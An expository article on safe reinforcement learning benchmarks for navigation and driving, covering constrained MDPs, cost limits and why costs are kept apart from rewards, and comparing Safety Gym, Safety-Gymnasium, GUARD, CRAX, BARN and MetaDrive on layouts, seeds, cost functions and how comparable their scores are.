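# Static benchmark environments for safe reinforcement learning in driving and navigation

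## Safe reinforcement learning and the ways a test can be fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it is doing. Programs trained this way have beaten strong human players at Go and StarCraft, and engineers apply the method to robots and self-driving cars. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some defined kind of harm below a stated level while doing the task. Most of the research takes place in simulators, where a collision hurts nobody, and research groups compare their methods by running them in the same few simulated environments.

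In a simple example, a small robot must reach a goal in a room with several circular hazard zones, which it can drive through but should not. The state is the whole situation at one time step: the positions of the robot, goal and zones, and the robot's speed. The action is a pair of numbers, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a reward, which is positive when the robot has moved closer to the goal and includes a bonus on arrival. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action from the robot's sensor readings. An episode is one run from reset to end, for example 1,000 time steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training means running thousands of episodes and adjusting the network so that actions that led to a high return become more likely.

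Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the hazard zones. If the shortest route to the goal crosses one, the robot earns the highest return by taking it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted two such episodes in *CRAX*, a recent suite of simulated robot tasks. A policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that does not account for harm, cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A policy trained under a safety constraint went around most of them and reached 31. Two episodes prove little about how much avoiding hazards usually reduces the number of goals reached, but they show why the two aims conflict.

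### Reward, cost and the cost limit

To express the conflict, researchers give the environment a second signal, the cost. In the simplest version the cost is 1 at every time step the robot spends in a hazard zone and 0 at every other step. The usual formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; "constrained" refers to a ceiling on cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym environments, used this form:

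$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode; $\tau\sim\pi$ means that the trajectory comes from running that policy. The reward and the cost at time step $t$ are $r_t$ and $c_t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the room the robot starts in, the physics, and the policy's choices. A person picks the cost limit $d$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among all policies whose average cost per episode is at most $d$. Ray and colleagues accordingly rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, whatever their returns.

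They set $d = 25$ with episodes of 1,000 steps. Dividing one by the other gives 0.025, so a policy exactly at the limit spends on average one step in forty inside a hazard zone or in some other unsafe contact. The number has become a convention, and both Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym, and Tomilin and colleagues kept it. It does not come from any standard for real robots. It also permits a good deal of harm, unevenly spread: nine clean episodes and a tenth with 250 unsafe steps satisfy it exactly. (Other kinds of constraint limit the worst episodes, or each step separately.)

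The definitions differ in ways that affect comparisons between papers. Ji and colleagues multiply the reward and cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later events count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never leaves the hazard zone accumulates a cost of about 100, compared with 1,000 without discounting, so a limit of 25 is looser with discounting. Tomilin and colleagues also discount in their definition, and they require the limit to hold from every starting state. However, they report the undiscounted sum averaged over 128 test episodes, and this average is the relevant figure when a paper calls a policy "safe".

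### Why the cost stays out of the reward

An easier way to discourage the robot from entering a hazard zone is to subtract a penalty from the reward, $r_t - w\,c_t$, and train as usual. The weight $w$ sets how much reward the robot loses for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot determine before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. Someone who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode cannot calculate whether $w$ should be 0.1 or 10. If the weight is too small, the robot drives through the zones, and if the weight is too large, the robot may learn nothing. They add that a fixed weight, even one that eventually produces a careful robot, does nothing to keep the robot within the limit during training.

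Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a sharper version of the argument for deep learning in general. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, where the constraint just holds. Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives the objective $\cos x + c\,\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ and the constraint fails. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, where the constraint holds but $\cos x$ is at its largest. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie, so no value of $c$ gives the solution $\arcsin \epsilon$.

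They chose that function because it fails, and in convex problems (roughly, those whose trade-off curve has no dents) the right weight does recover the constrained answer. But neural-network training is rarely convex, and similar jumps occur in practice. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the penalty weight for stepping on lava in a simulated task from 0 to 1. When the penalty was added to the reward, the smallest non-zero weight tested, 0.01, already pushed lava visits close to the minimum. None of the weights tested would have suited a designer willing to accept a moderate number of visits.

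*CRAX* supports the same conclusion. It compares a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight with PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the weight while the cost limit is broken and lowers it when the limit is met. Each ran on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The fixed-weight version met the limit on seven tasks at the lowest level, three at the middle level and two at the highest. PPO-Lagrangian met it on seven at the lowest level and all eight at both harder levels, but failed to reach high rewards. Searching for a better fixed weight for each task takes a full training run per try. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where a network had to set at least half its parameters to zero, a systematic search took seven runs.

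*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, illustrates the mathematical problem underlying the tuning problem with an example that has two places, left and right, and a single step that counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on the task and 1 on safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the task and −1 on safety. The average safety score must not fall below zero. If three episodes in four start on the left, always moving breaks this constraint, while always staying meets it and earns an average of 0.25 on the task. The best permitted policy moves from the left one time in three and earns an average of 0.5.

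No weighted sum of the two scores makes that policy the only optimal one. With weight $w$ on safety, moving is worth $1 - w$ and staying is worth 0, so the agent should always move when $w$ is below 1 and always stay when $w$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy ties, including the unsafe ones. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) showed more generally, in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, that for a class of problems that includes CMDPs, no reward function that stays the same over time can express the goal.

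Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism methods that penalise only the excess over the limit, which keeps $d$ in the formula. *CSPO* (2026) describes a different weakness in these methods. With a smooth penalty, exact agreement with the constrained problem typically requires an infinitely large coefficient, and large coefficients make training noisy and the policy overcautious. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a weighted sum suits a soft preference, such as a smoother ride. Avoiding pedestrians is not a soft preference, and a stated limit is more practical for it because anyone can check whether the policy meets the limit. Relaxing the limit is also a visible change, whereas lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

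### The specification objection

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning reply that somebody still has to write the cost function. A mistake in the cost function can produce an unsafe agent, just as a mistake in the reward function can. In their view, the constraint only moves the problem of specifying what people want from one formula to another.

In the easier of Safety Gym's two constrained versions of the goal-reaching task, for example, the room contains a fragile vase, but the environment assigns no cost to hitting it. A robot can therefore hit the vase on its way to the goal and still finish with a cost of zero.

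Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function just as well, so constraints do not compete with that line of work. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, while a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

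The second answer is plausible but remains a conjecture, because every cost function in their experiments is hand-written and no experiment transfers a learned one between tasks. The first does not fully answer the objection, because a cost function learned from people can also be wrong. The objection therefore still applies to real streets and homes. It hardly arises inside a benchmark, where the people who built the environment also decided what counts as harm. Benchmark results can show whether a method obeys the cost function it is given, but they give no evidence on whether anyone could write the right one for a busy junction.

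### What "static" can mean

A correct cost function and a policy that meets its limit in training still leave a gap. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, and that penalties offer no better protection. How much a test reveals about this depends on what changes between training and testing, and on what stays the same. Writers often call benchmarks "static", but the word covers at least six arrangements:

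- One identical layout: start, goal and hazard zones have the same coordinates in every episode, so the robot can learn a single path by heart.
- A finite list of scenarios: a driving simulator (MetaDrive is the best-known in this field) generates 100 numbered roads, and every episode takes place on one of them.
- A fixed distribution: each episode brings a new room, but the generator always scatters ten zones of the same size over the same floor area.
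- Immobile obstacles: a pillar stays where it is for the whole episode, unlike a vehicle that crosses the robot's path.
- Scripted or replayed traffic: another car follows its recorded path and brakes at the twelfth second, even if the tested car has already stopped in front of it.
- A frozen dataset: the agent learns from a million stored time steps of other robots' driving and never acts in the room while it learns.

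The best-known goal-reaching suites redraw their layouts at the start of every episode, so they are static only in the sense that the distribution of layouts is fixed. Ray and colleagues chose this design because they worried that older test environments, such as Atari games, demanded little or no generalisation, and they wanted to stop agents from memorising particular trajectories. Ji and colleagues inherited and extended the tasks. Within an episode, the layout stays the same except that the goal moves when the robot reaches it.

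A policy that scores well in such a suite has therefore handled layouts it had not seen before, but they were similar to the training layouts because Safety Gym has no separate test set and uses the same generator for training and testing. The generator's settings are also part of the problem the policy solves. In the two-place example above, cutting the share of left-hand starts from 75 to 60 per cent doubles the best probability of moving, from one third to two thirds. A policy tuned to one mix of starting situations can take too much or too little risk in another, even when none of the individual situations is new.

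These arrangements can also be combined, so two benchmarks may both be "static" without holding any of the same things fixed. Some Safety Gym tasks pair newly sampled layouts with moving objects. A driving test can put replayed traffic on roads the car has never driven, or reactive traffic on roads it has driven before.

The word "seed" adds to the confusion because it refers to two different numbers. A scenario seed is part of the test and determines which situation the simulator generates, so the seed 17 always produces the same road. A training seed fixes the randomness of one training run, such as the network's initial weights and the agent's early random actions. Repeating the training with several training seeds shows how much of a result is luck, while testing on many scenario seeds shows how the trained policy copes with different situations. A paper that reports "ten seeds" may mean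 either, and ten training runs on a single road provide no evidence about how the policy would perform on another road.

Early papers underestimated how much the number of training seeds matters. Ray and colleagues used three. Tomilin and colleagues ran 20 on each of their eight easiest tasks and found that the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average final score was about 40 per cent of the average with three seeds and about 22 per cent with five. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance.

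## Goal-reaching environments with obstacles and hazard zones

The room in the opening example is a simplified version of a task from Safety Gym. Later suites reused many of its tasks, often under the same names. Tomilin and colleagues describe one of these suites, Safety-Gymnasium, as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, in which the agent sends graded motor commands instead of choosing from a fixed set of moves. Scores from different suites may not be comparable even when the task names match, because the robots, obstacles and cost functions have changed.

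### How Safety Gym builds a room

Safety Gym consists of a construction kit and a set of ready-made environments. A user of the kit chooses a robot, a task, how many obstacles of each kind to include, and the floor areas where each kind may appear. MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, then computes how everything moves.

Ray and colleagues provided three robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has separate controls for turning and driving. Car has two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it must coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each and must learn to walk before it can navigate. Its designers shaped it so that random movements would keep it upright and carry it some distance.

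Each environment has one of three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives into a marked circle. In Button, it touches the highlighted button among several placed around the room. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. In all three, when the robot succeeds, a new target appears immediately and the episode continues.

Five kinds of element can make a room unsafe:

- Hazards are the circular zones already described, which have no physical substance.
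- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile objects. The robot should neither touch nor move them.
- Pillars are rigid and immobile, so a robot that hits one also has to get around it.
- Wrong buttons occur only in the Button task. The button that was the target a moment ago becomes a forbidden object as soon as another one lights up.
- Gremlins are objects that move quickly, and the robot has to keep out of their path.

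At every time step the simulator returns a cost for each kind of element and a combined cost. In the ready-made environments, the combined cost is 1 if anything unsafe happened during the step and 0 otherwise. A robot standing in a hazard zone receives a combined cost of 1 even if it is also touching a vase, and lightly brushing a vase adds the same cost per step as ramming a pillar. The software sets no cost limit, and the commonly used limit of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments.

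The robot navigates with motion sensors and simulated lidar. Real lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. Safety Gym can imitate this by tracing rays, but by default it uses a shortcut called pseudo-lidar. The simulator divides the directions around the robot into bins and uses its own list of objects to enter a value for each one in the matching bin. Each lidar registers only one kind of object, so the robot gets separate readings for hazards, vases and the goal. It therefore doesn't have to tell vases from hazards, and pillars don't hide the objects behind them. Recognising obstacles and coping with hidden ones are a large part of the difficulty for real robots, and a good score with pseudo-lidar is not evidence of either skill.

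### Difficulty levels

Three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels combine into 27 ready-made environments. The nine at level 0 contain no unsafe elements, and researchers use them to check whether an algorithm can do the task at all. The 18 at levels 1 and 2 have constraints.

At level 1, the Goal and Push rooms contain hazards, and the Button rooms contain hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons. Goal also has one vase and Push has one pillar, but hitting them incurs no cost. Level 2 adds more hazards to every room, more gremlins to the Button rooms, and vases in Goal and pillars in Push that do incur a cost when hit. Only the Button rooms have obstacles that move by themselves, so results on Goal and Push alone provide no evidence about how an agent handles moving obstacles.

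Level 2 requires much more caution than level 1. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, which ignores cost, on Safety-Gymnasium's version of the Goal task with the Point robot, and it accumulated a cost of 48 per episode at level 1 and 159 at level 2. To meet a limit of 25, a constrained method has to reduce that cost by about half at level 1 and by more than four-fifths at level 2.

Ray and colleagues also suggest training a robot at level 1, moving it to level 2, and measuring how quickly it adapts to the new safety requirements. The reverse experiment would keep the safety requirements and change the task, to see whether the robot forgets how to act safely as it learns. The first experiment needs only the ready-made environments, but the second requires building new ones with the construction kit.

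### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot. The simulator draws a new random layout of the room at each reset. Positions can take any value within their permitted areas, so the same layout almost never occurs twice.

The robot then acts for 1,000 steps, sending turning and driving commands between −1 and 1. Tomilin and colleagues write out the reward for their own version of the task:

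$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{dist}}\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \alpha_{\text{goal}}\, n_{\text{reached}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$, $n_{\text{reached}}$ counts goals reached, and the two $\alpha$ values are fixed weights. Over a whole trip to one goal, the intermediate distances cancel, so the first part adds up to $\alpha_{\text{dist}}$ times the difference between the starting distance and the final distance, whatever route the robot took. A detour around a hazard zone therefore does not reduce this part of the reward, but it takes longer, so the robot reaches fewer goals before step 1,000.

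When the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves, but the robot continues from where it is, the hazards stay in place, and the vase remains wherever the robot may have pushed it. A skilled robot reaches many goals this way, so one episode tests many routes through the same arrangement of hazards.

Entering a hazard zone neither slows the robot nor ends the episode, so a robot that drives through a hazard at step 10 can still earn a full return. A car that hits a pedestrian cannot continue its trip unaffected, which is one reason to be careful about interpreting "cost" in these suites as a count of accidents.

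The configuration fixes other features for every episode: the number and size of the hazards, the areas where they may appear, the robot's body and motors, and the rule that assigns cost. A policy can come to depend on any of these. For example, a robot that has learned to pass just clear of a zone's edge may depend on every zone having the same radius.

### What the successors kept and changed

Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) moved this kind of test from the MuJoCo physics engine to Bullet. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) credit it with high-fidelity robots but note that it has few robot types and only navigation tasks.

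Safety-Gymnasium appeared in 2023, partly because Safety Gym relied on linking software that its developers had stopped supporting after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments directly on MuJoCo and kept the three robots, but adjusted the models of Point and Car, which had oscillated too much while running. They also added Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors, and Racecar, which steers its front wheels up to about 45 degrees each way and is closer to a real car than Point or Car.

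They also added tasks without scattered obstacles. In the Velocity tasks, a walking robot earns more reward by moving faster, and the cost at each step is

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} > v_{\text{limit}}\right]$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its speeds in the two directions of the plane and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for driving around a circle, part of which lies beyond a boundary that it must not cross. The speed limit and the boundary are fixed numbers, so the policy faces the same constraint in every episode. In this respect the added tasks are more static than Goal.

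The camera tasks do not provide pseudo-lidar, so the robot has to recognise obstacles from colour images, with or without depth. One group of scenes shows a construction site, where the robot has to stop at marked positions, keep out of dangerous areas and, at level 2, avoid exhaust fans. Another shows a race track with grass and roadside objects. The suite also includes robots whose limbs are controlled by several agents, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball, but these are rarely relevant to navigation research.

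GUARD builds on Safety Gym's code and extends it in a different direction. Zhao and colleagues argue that Safety Gym lacks complex robots such as drones and arms, tasks with real interaction such as chasing and defending, and realistic contact in which objects bounce off each other. Their suite has seven types of task and eight types of constraint. Obstacles differ in whether the robot can pass through them, whether they can move, and whether they occupy the ground or the air. (The paper's introduction counts 11 robots, its description of the test suite 8.)

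Zhao and colleagues claim that these options comprehensively cover the safety requirements of real-world applications, which is too strong a claim for eight constraint types in a simulator. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that their own suite omits some concerns, such as those that arise when people and robots work together.

CRAX, from June 2026, has eight tasks, each with three levels. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are adapted from Safety-Gymnasium. In the four new tasks, a humanoid crouches under a low ceiling, a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground, a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones, and an arm reaches for a target. Only Goal, Push and Circle are navigation tasks.

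CRAX is designed mainly for speed. It simulates thousands of copies of a room in parallel, using a version of MuJoCo that runs on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks and the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second on one task and about a million on the other two, between 25 and 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They built CRAX themselves and compared the two suites on only one machine, but a gap this large is unlikely to vanish on another. The version of MuJoCo that CRAX uses does not yet support every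 type of collision, which limits the scenes CRAX can contain.

| Suite | Simulation | Robots | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | MuJoCo | 3 | 3 | Original design |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Bullet | A few | Navigation only | Different physics engine |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | MuJoCo; graphics processor for the hand tasks | 5 for navigation, plus walking models | 6, plus hand tasks | Retuned Point and Car, speed limits, camera scenes |
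| GUARD (2023) | MuJoCo | 8 or 11 | 7 | Drones, arms, chasing and defending |
| CRAX (2026) | MuJoCo on a graphics processor | 8 | 8 | Speed, graded costs, harder rooms |

Unlike Safety Gym, CRAX has no level without constraints, and each task varies one main parameter. In Circle, for example, the boundary closes in from 1.125 to 0.975 units from the centre. Level 1 of Goal has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through, level 2 has 8 hazards and 8 solid obstacles, and level 3 has 12 hazards and 8 obstacles. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that on the low-ceiling and stepping tasks, PPO ends below the cost limit at level 1 without accounting for cost. The limit is therefore not a real constraint there, and staying below it is very little evidence that a method is safe.

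### Task names, default settings and subsets

Researchers usually use ready-made environments instead of building these rooms themselves. Each environment has an identifier, such as `Safexp-PointGoal1-v0`, which gives the robot, task, level and version number. One line of code loads it with its default settings. Two groups that load the same identifier from the same release work with the same sensors, reward weights and distribution of rooms. The identifier does not specify the cost limit, training length or algorithm settings, so a paper has to report these separately.

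Few groups run every environment. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps per run and Doggo for 100 million, so one run on each of the 18 constrained environments takes 720 million steps. For groups with less computing power, they recommend SG6, a subset of six environments (PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1) that takes 150 million steps and includes every robot, task and constrained level at least once.

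The subset leans towards easier environments, because four of the six use Point and five are at level 1. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian achieved on average 38 per cent of PPO's return on the six environments, but only 24 per cent on all 18. A method can therefore look better simply because it was tested on SG6, and averages over different subsets should not appear in the same table.

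### Why equal names need not give comparable scores

Papers usually shorten the environment identifiers. Ray and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both report results for "PointGoal1", without the prefix or version number, although the environments come from different suites. The task is the same, but Ji and colleagues retuned the robot so that it oscillates less, which should make it easier to steer past the edge of a hazard zone. If a newer method scores higher in the newer suite, part of the gain may come from the retuning.

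Published results for environments with the same name can differ widely. On CarPush1, the average cost in Ray and colleagues' training curves stays below 100 per episode for every method, including PPO, while Ji and colleagues report 181 for PPO. The retuned Car may explain some of this gap, as may differences in the PPO code. Chance could also have contributed, since both groups used only a few training runs. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes, which is a good reason not to compare the figures directly.

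CRAX differs more from its parent suite. Its Point is a sphere that can move in any direction, whereas Safety Gym's Point has to turn first. The arena has walls, more goals and denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes. Its levels also work differently. In Push, the goal moves at levels 2 and 3, so the robot has to anticipate where it will be.

The cost function has changed as well. For round hazards that the robot can drive through, CRAX computes

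$$c_t = \sum_i c_{\text{prox}} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the robot's distance from the centre of hazard $i$, $r_i$ is the hazard's radius and $c_{\text{prox}}$ is a fixed weight. Suppose that the weight is 1. A step at the centre of a zone then costs 1, a step halfway out costs 0.5, and a step at nine-tenths of the radius costs 0.1. A limit of 25 allows 25 steps at the centre or 250 near the edge. In Safety Gym it allows 25 steps anywhere inside. The graded version is arguably more sensible, since it treats a near miss as less serious than a direct hit, but it means that "cost below 25" is a different requirement in the two suites.

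Episode length also affects how strict a limit is. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 throughout, but an episode lasts 200 steps in the arm task, 1,000 in Goal and 2,000 in Push. If every unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, the limit allows one unsafe step in eight in the arm task and one in eighty in Push.

With these changes, PPO's return on the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot rose from about 26 in Safety-Gymnasium to 37 in CRAX, and its cost rose from 48 to 100. Some papers divide each score by PPO's score from the same suite, which removes the difference in scale but does not make the problems equally hard, because a method has to cut PPO's cost by half in Safety-Gymnasium and by three-quarters in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues warn that absolute scores on the redesigned tasks are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers.

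They tested how closely the two suites agree on a nearly identical task. They chose the Velocity task with Ant because both suites use the same robot body and the same speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, and there are no obstacles to redesign. They set episodes to 1,000 steps in CRAX, turned off its reward scaling, and trained PPO-Lagrangian for 2 million steps with ten seeds in each suite.

The CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium versions both ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. CRAX reached its plateau after about 1 million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for Safety-Gymnasium, and exceeded the cost limit by less during training. Returns started at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX passes the policy's commands through a function that keeps them within range. In Safety-Gymnasium, the policy could send commands outside the range, and the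 reward function penalized them before the simulator clipped them.

The experiment supports comparing final scores on this one task, at least for this method. It is evidence against comparing learning speed or the harm done during training, since these differed even with the same robot, speed limit and type of algorithm. The remaining differences were in how the two simulators handle contact and how PPO-Lagrangian was implemented, which a paper's results table seldom shows. The experiment also does not support comparing Goal or Push across suites, because the rooms are different.

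Robot names are no safer than task names. GUARD's Humanoid has fixed arms and 6 controls, while the Humanoid in CRAX has 17.

### Obstacle courses as a finite list

In the Goal tasks of Safety Gym and CRAX, a generator supplies new positions whenever they are needed. BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) instead has a finite set of obstacle courses: 300 with static obstacles, 100 with moving boxes and 100 with moving walls. A ground robot has to cross each course from a start to a goal without hitting anything. Researchers train on some of the courses and test on the others.

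A fixed list of courses makes comparisons more exact. Two groups can test their robots on the same courses, and when a robot fails on one, anyone can rerun it to look for the reason. In Safety Gym, by contrast, two groups that each average 100 test episodes will normally have used 200 different rooms, so a small difference between their results may come from the rooms alone. If the list includes held-out courses, it can also reveal when a robot has memorised its training courses instead of learning to navigate, because the robot will cross those courses easily but fail on the held-out ones.

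The drawback is the small number of situations. If a group holds out 50 static courses, each counts for two percentage points of the success rate, and rare failures are hard to detect. A policy that fails on one course in 200 still has a 78 per cent chance of passing all 50. When the list is public, developers who try many versions of a method and publish the one with the best test score also gradually fit the method to those 50 courses, even though no policy trains on them. With a generator, they can tune only to its general settings, because the individual rooms do not recur.

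The two designs are compatible. Ray and colleagues note that their environment builder makes it easy to separate training layouts from test layouts. An experimenter could use a fixed list of scenario seeds to generate any number of PointGoal1 layouts, some for training and the rest for testing.

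## Driving environments and their fixed scenarios

MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator used in several comparisons of safe-driving methods. Lists of scenario seeds are standard in MetaDrive, but few Safety Gym studies use them. Li, Peng and colleagues (*MetaDrive*, 2021) built the simulator because others offered too few roads, and a car that had learned to drive in one simulated town often failed in another. They gave up photorealistic graphics for speed. With ten other vehicles on the road, the simulator ran at about 300 frames per second on a standard PC, and researchers can run more than 100 copies in parallel.

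### How MetaDrive builds a road

A generated map consists of road blocks. The original simulator has seven types: straight roads, curves, ramps, forks where the number of lanes changes, roundabouts, three-way intersections and four-way intersections. Each type has parameters, such as the number of lanes, their width and the sharpness of a bend, and each parameter has a permitted range. Blocks join at sockets, which are short straight pieces of road at the ends of the lanes. A three-way intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

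The map algorithm, Block Incremental Generation, adds one block at a time:

1. It picks a block type, giving each type the same probability.
2. It draws the block's parameters at random from their permitted ranges.
3. It picks one socket on the new block and one on the existing road network, and rotates the block until the two line up.
4. It checks whether any lane of the new block crosses the existing network. If one does, it discards the block and goes back to step 1, up to a fixed number of tries.
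5. If the block fits, the algorithm keeps it and moves on to the next. If every try fails, it removes the previous block and tries a different one in its place.

Suppose a user asks for three blocks. The algorithm first draws a gentle curve. It then draws a roundabout and attaches one of its sockets to the end of the curve. The two blocks do not overlap, so the roundabout stays, with three exits free. Next, the algorithm draws a long, sharp curve and attaches it to the left-hand exit, but discards it because it crosses the first block. It then draws a straight road and attaches it to the opposite exit, where it fits. MetaDrive's letter code for the finished map is "COS", for circular, roundabout and straight. If no third block had fitted within the permitted number of tries, the algorithm would have removed the roundabout and drawn a new second block.

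Because of the overlap check, two roads can cross only inside an intersection block, so there are no bridges or underpasses. Large and sharply bent blocks also overlap the existing network more often, so finished maps probably contain fewer of them than the equal probabilities in step 1 suggest.

Users can fix the sequence of blocks and let only their shapes vary randomly. For example, "SCrRX" specifies a straight road, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection. Every map generated from the same sequence requires the same manoeuvres in the same order.

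### What the car observes and what it earns

At each time step, the policy receives three groups of numbers. The first contains 240 values from a simulated lidar with a range of 50 metres, each giving the relative distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. The second describes the car's steering, heading, speed and distance from the left and right boundaries. The third gives the relative positions of upcoming checkpoints, which MetaDrive places about every 50 metres along the route. The policy then outputs one command for steering and one for accelerating or braking.

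Unlike Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar, MetaDrive's lidar gives a cone and a lorry at the same distance the same value, and a near object hides whatever is behind it. If the lidar's 240 rays are evenly spread around the car, neighbouring rays are 1.3 metres apart at the limit of the range and 26 centimetres apart at 10 metres, so a traffic cone can go undetected until the car is fairly close. The standard observation includes no camera images, although MetaDrive can produce them. Li and colleagues found that policies learned faster from the numerical observations than from images.

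The reward at each step is

$$R = c_1 R_{\text{disp}} + c_2 R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{term}}, \qquad c_1 = 1,\; c_2 = 0.1$$

The first term, $R_{\text{disp}} = d_t - d_{t-1}$, is the distance in metres that the car has moved along its lane since the previous step. The second, $R_{\text{speed}} = v_t / v_{\max}$, is its speed as a fraction of 80 kilometres per hour. The third applies only at the last step, when the other two are zero. It is +10 if the car reaches the destination and −5 if it crashes or leaves the road.

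Most of the total reward comes from distance travelled. On a 300-metre route, a car that arrives earns about 300 for its progress and 10 for arriving, plus the speed term. A car that crashes after 200 metres earns about 200 and loses 5. The crash penalty equals the reward for only five metres of driving, so the car loses far more reward by missing the last 100 metres.

The speed term does little by itself to encourage fast driving. A faster car collects a larger speed reward at each step but needs proportionally fewer steps, so the total over a completed route is almost the same at any speed. The pressure to drive fast comes mainly from the maximum episode length and from discounting. Li and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the same reward worth more when it comes earlier.

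### The safety version

For research on safe exploration, MetaDrive scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles over the generated roads. More obstacles make the task harder. The simulator adds a cost of 1 at every time step in which the car is colliding with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building. Hitting a vehicle or obstacle no longer ends the episode.

Letting a car drive on after a crash is unrealistic, but it helps training. In *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for comparing safe-driving methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that agents could not learn to drive properly if the episode ended at the first unsafe step. An untrained car hits something almost at once, so it would rarely reach the rest of the road.

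The change also makes the separate cost necessary, because the car no longer loses the reward for the rest of the route when it crashes.

MetaDrive's cost measures time in collision rather than the number of crashes. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 30 steps receives a cost of 30, while one thrown clear by a hard impact after one step receives a cost of 1. Li and colleagues set the cost limit at 1 per episode, compared with the usual 25 in Safety Gym. A policy at that limit averages one step in collision per episode. This is strict compared with the goal-reaching suites but would still be alarming in a real car.

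MetaDrive's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* gives a default cost of 1 when the car leaves the road, hits a vehicle or hits an object, with a maximum of 1 per step. Unlike the paper's list, this function includes leaving the road and omits sidewalks and buildings. The settings include a cost for hitting a person, but the function for generated maps never uses it. This has little effect because the generated scenes in the original simulator contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

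Leaving the road ends the episode by default. It adds at most 1 to the total under that setting, however dangerous the exit was, but contact with a barrier can add far more.

The documented reward function also makes results harder to compare. In any step with a collision, it replaces the whole reward with −5, whether or not the episode ends there. The documentation describes the safety version's reward as similar. If a group leaves this penalty on, the reward already discourages collisions, and an algorithm that ignores cost will look safer than it would with a purely task-based reward. Papers that use the safety version therefore need to report the penalty settings along with the cost limit.

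### Scenario seeds as a finite list

MetaDrive can generate an unlimited number of roads, but most experiments use a numbered subset. The example on the *Environments* page of MetaDrive's documentation uses 1,000 scenarios for training (seeds 1000 to 1999) and 200 for testing (seeds 0 to 199).

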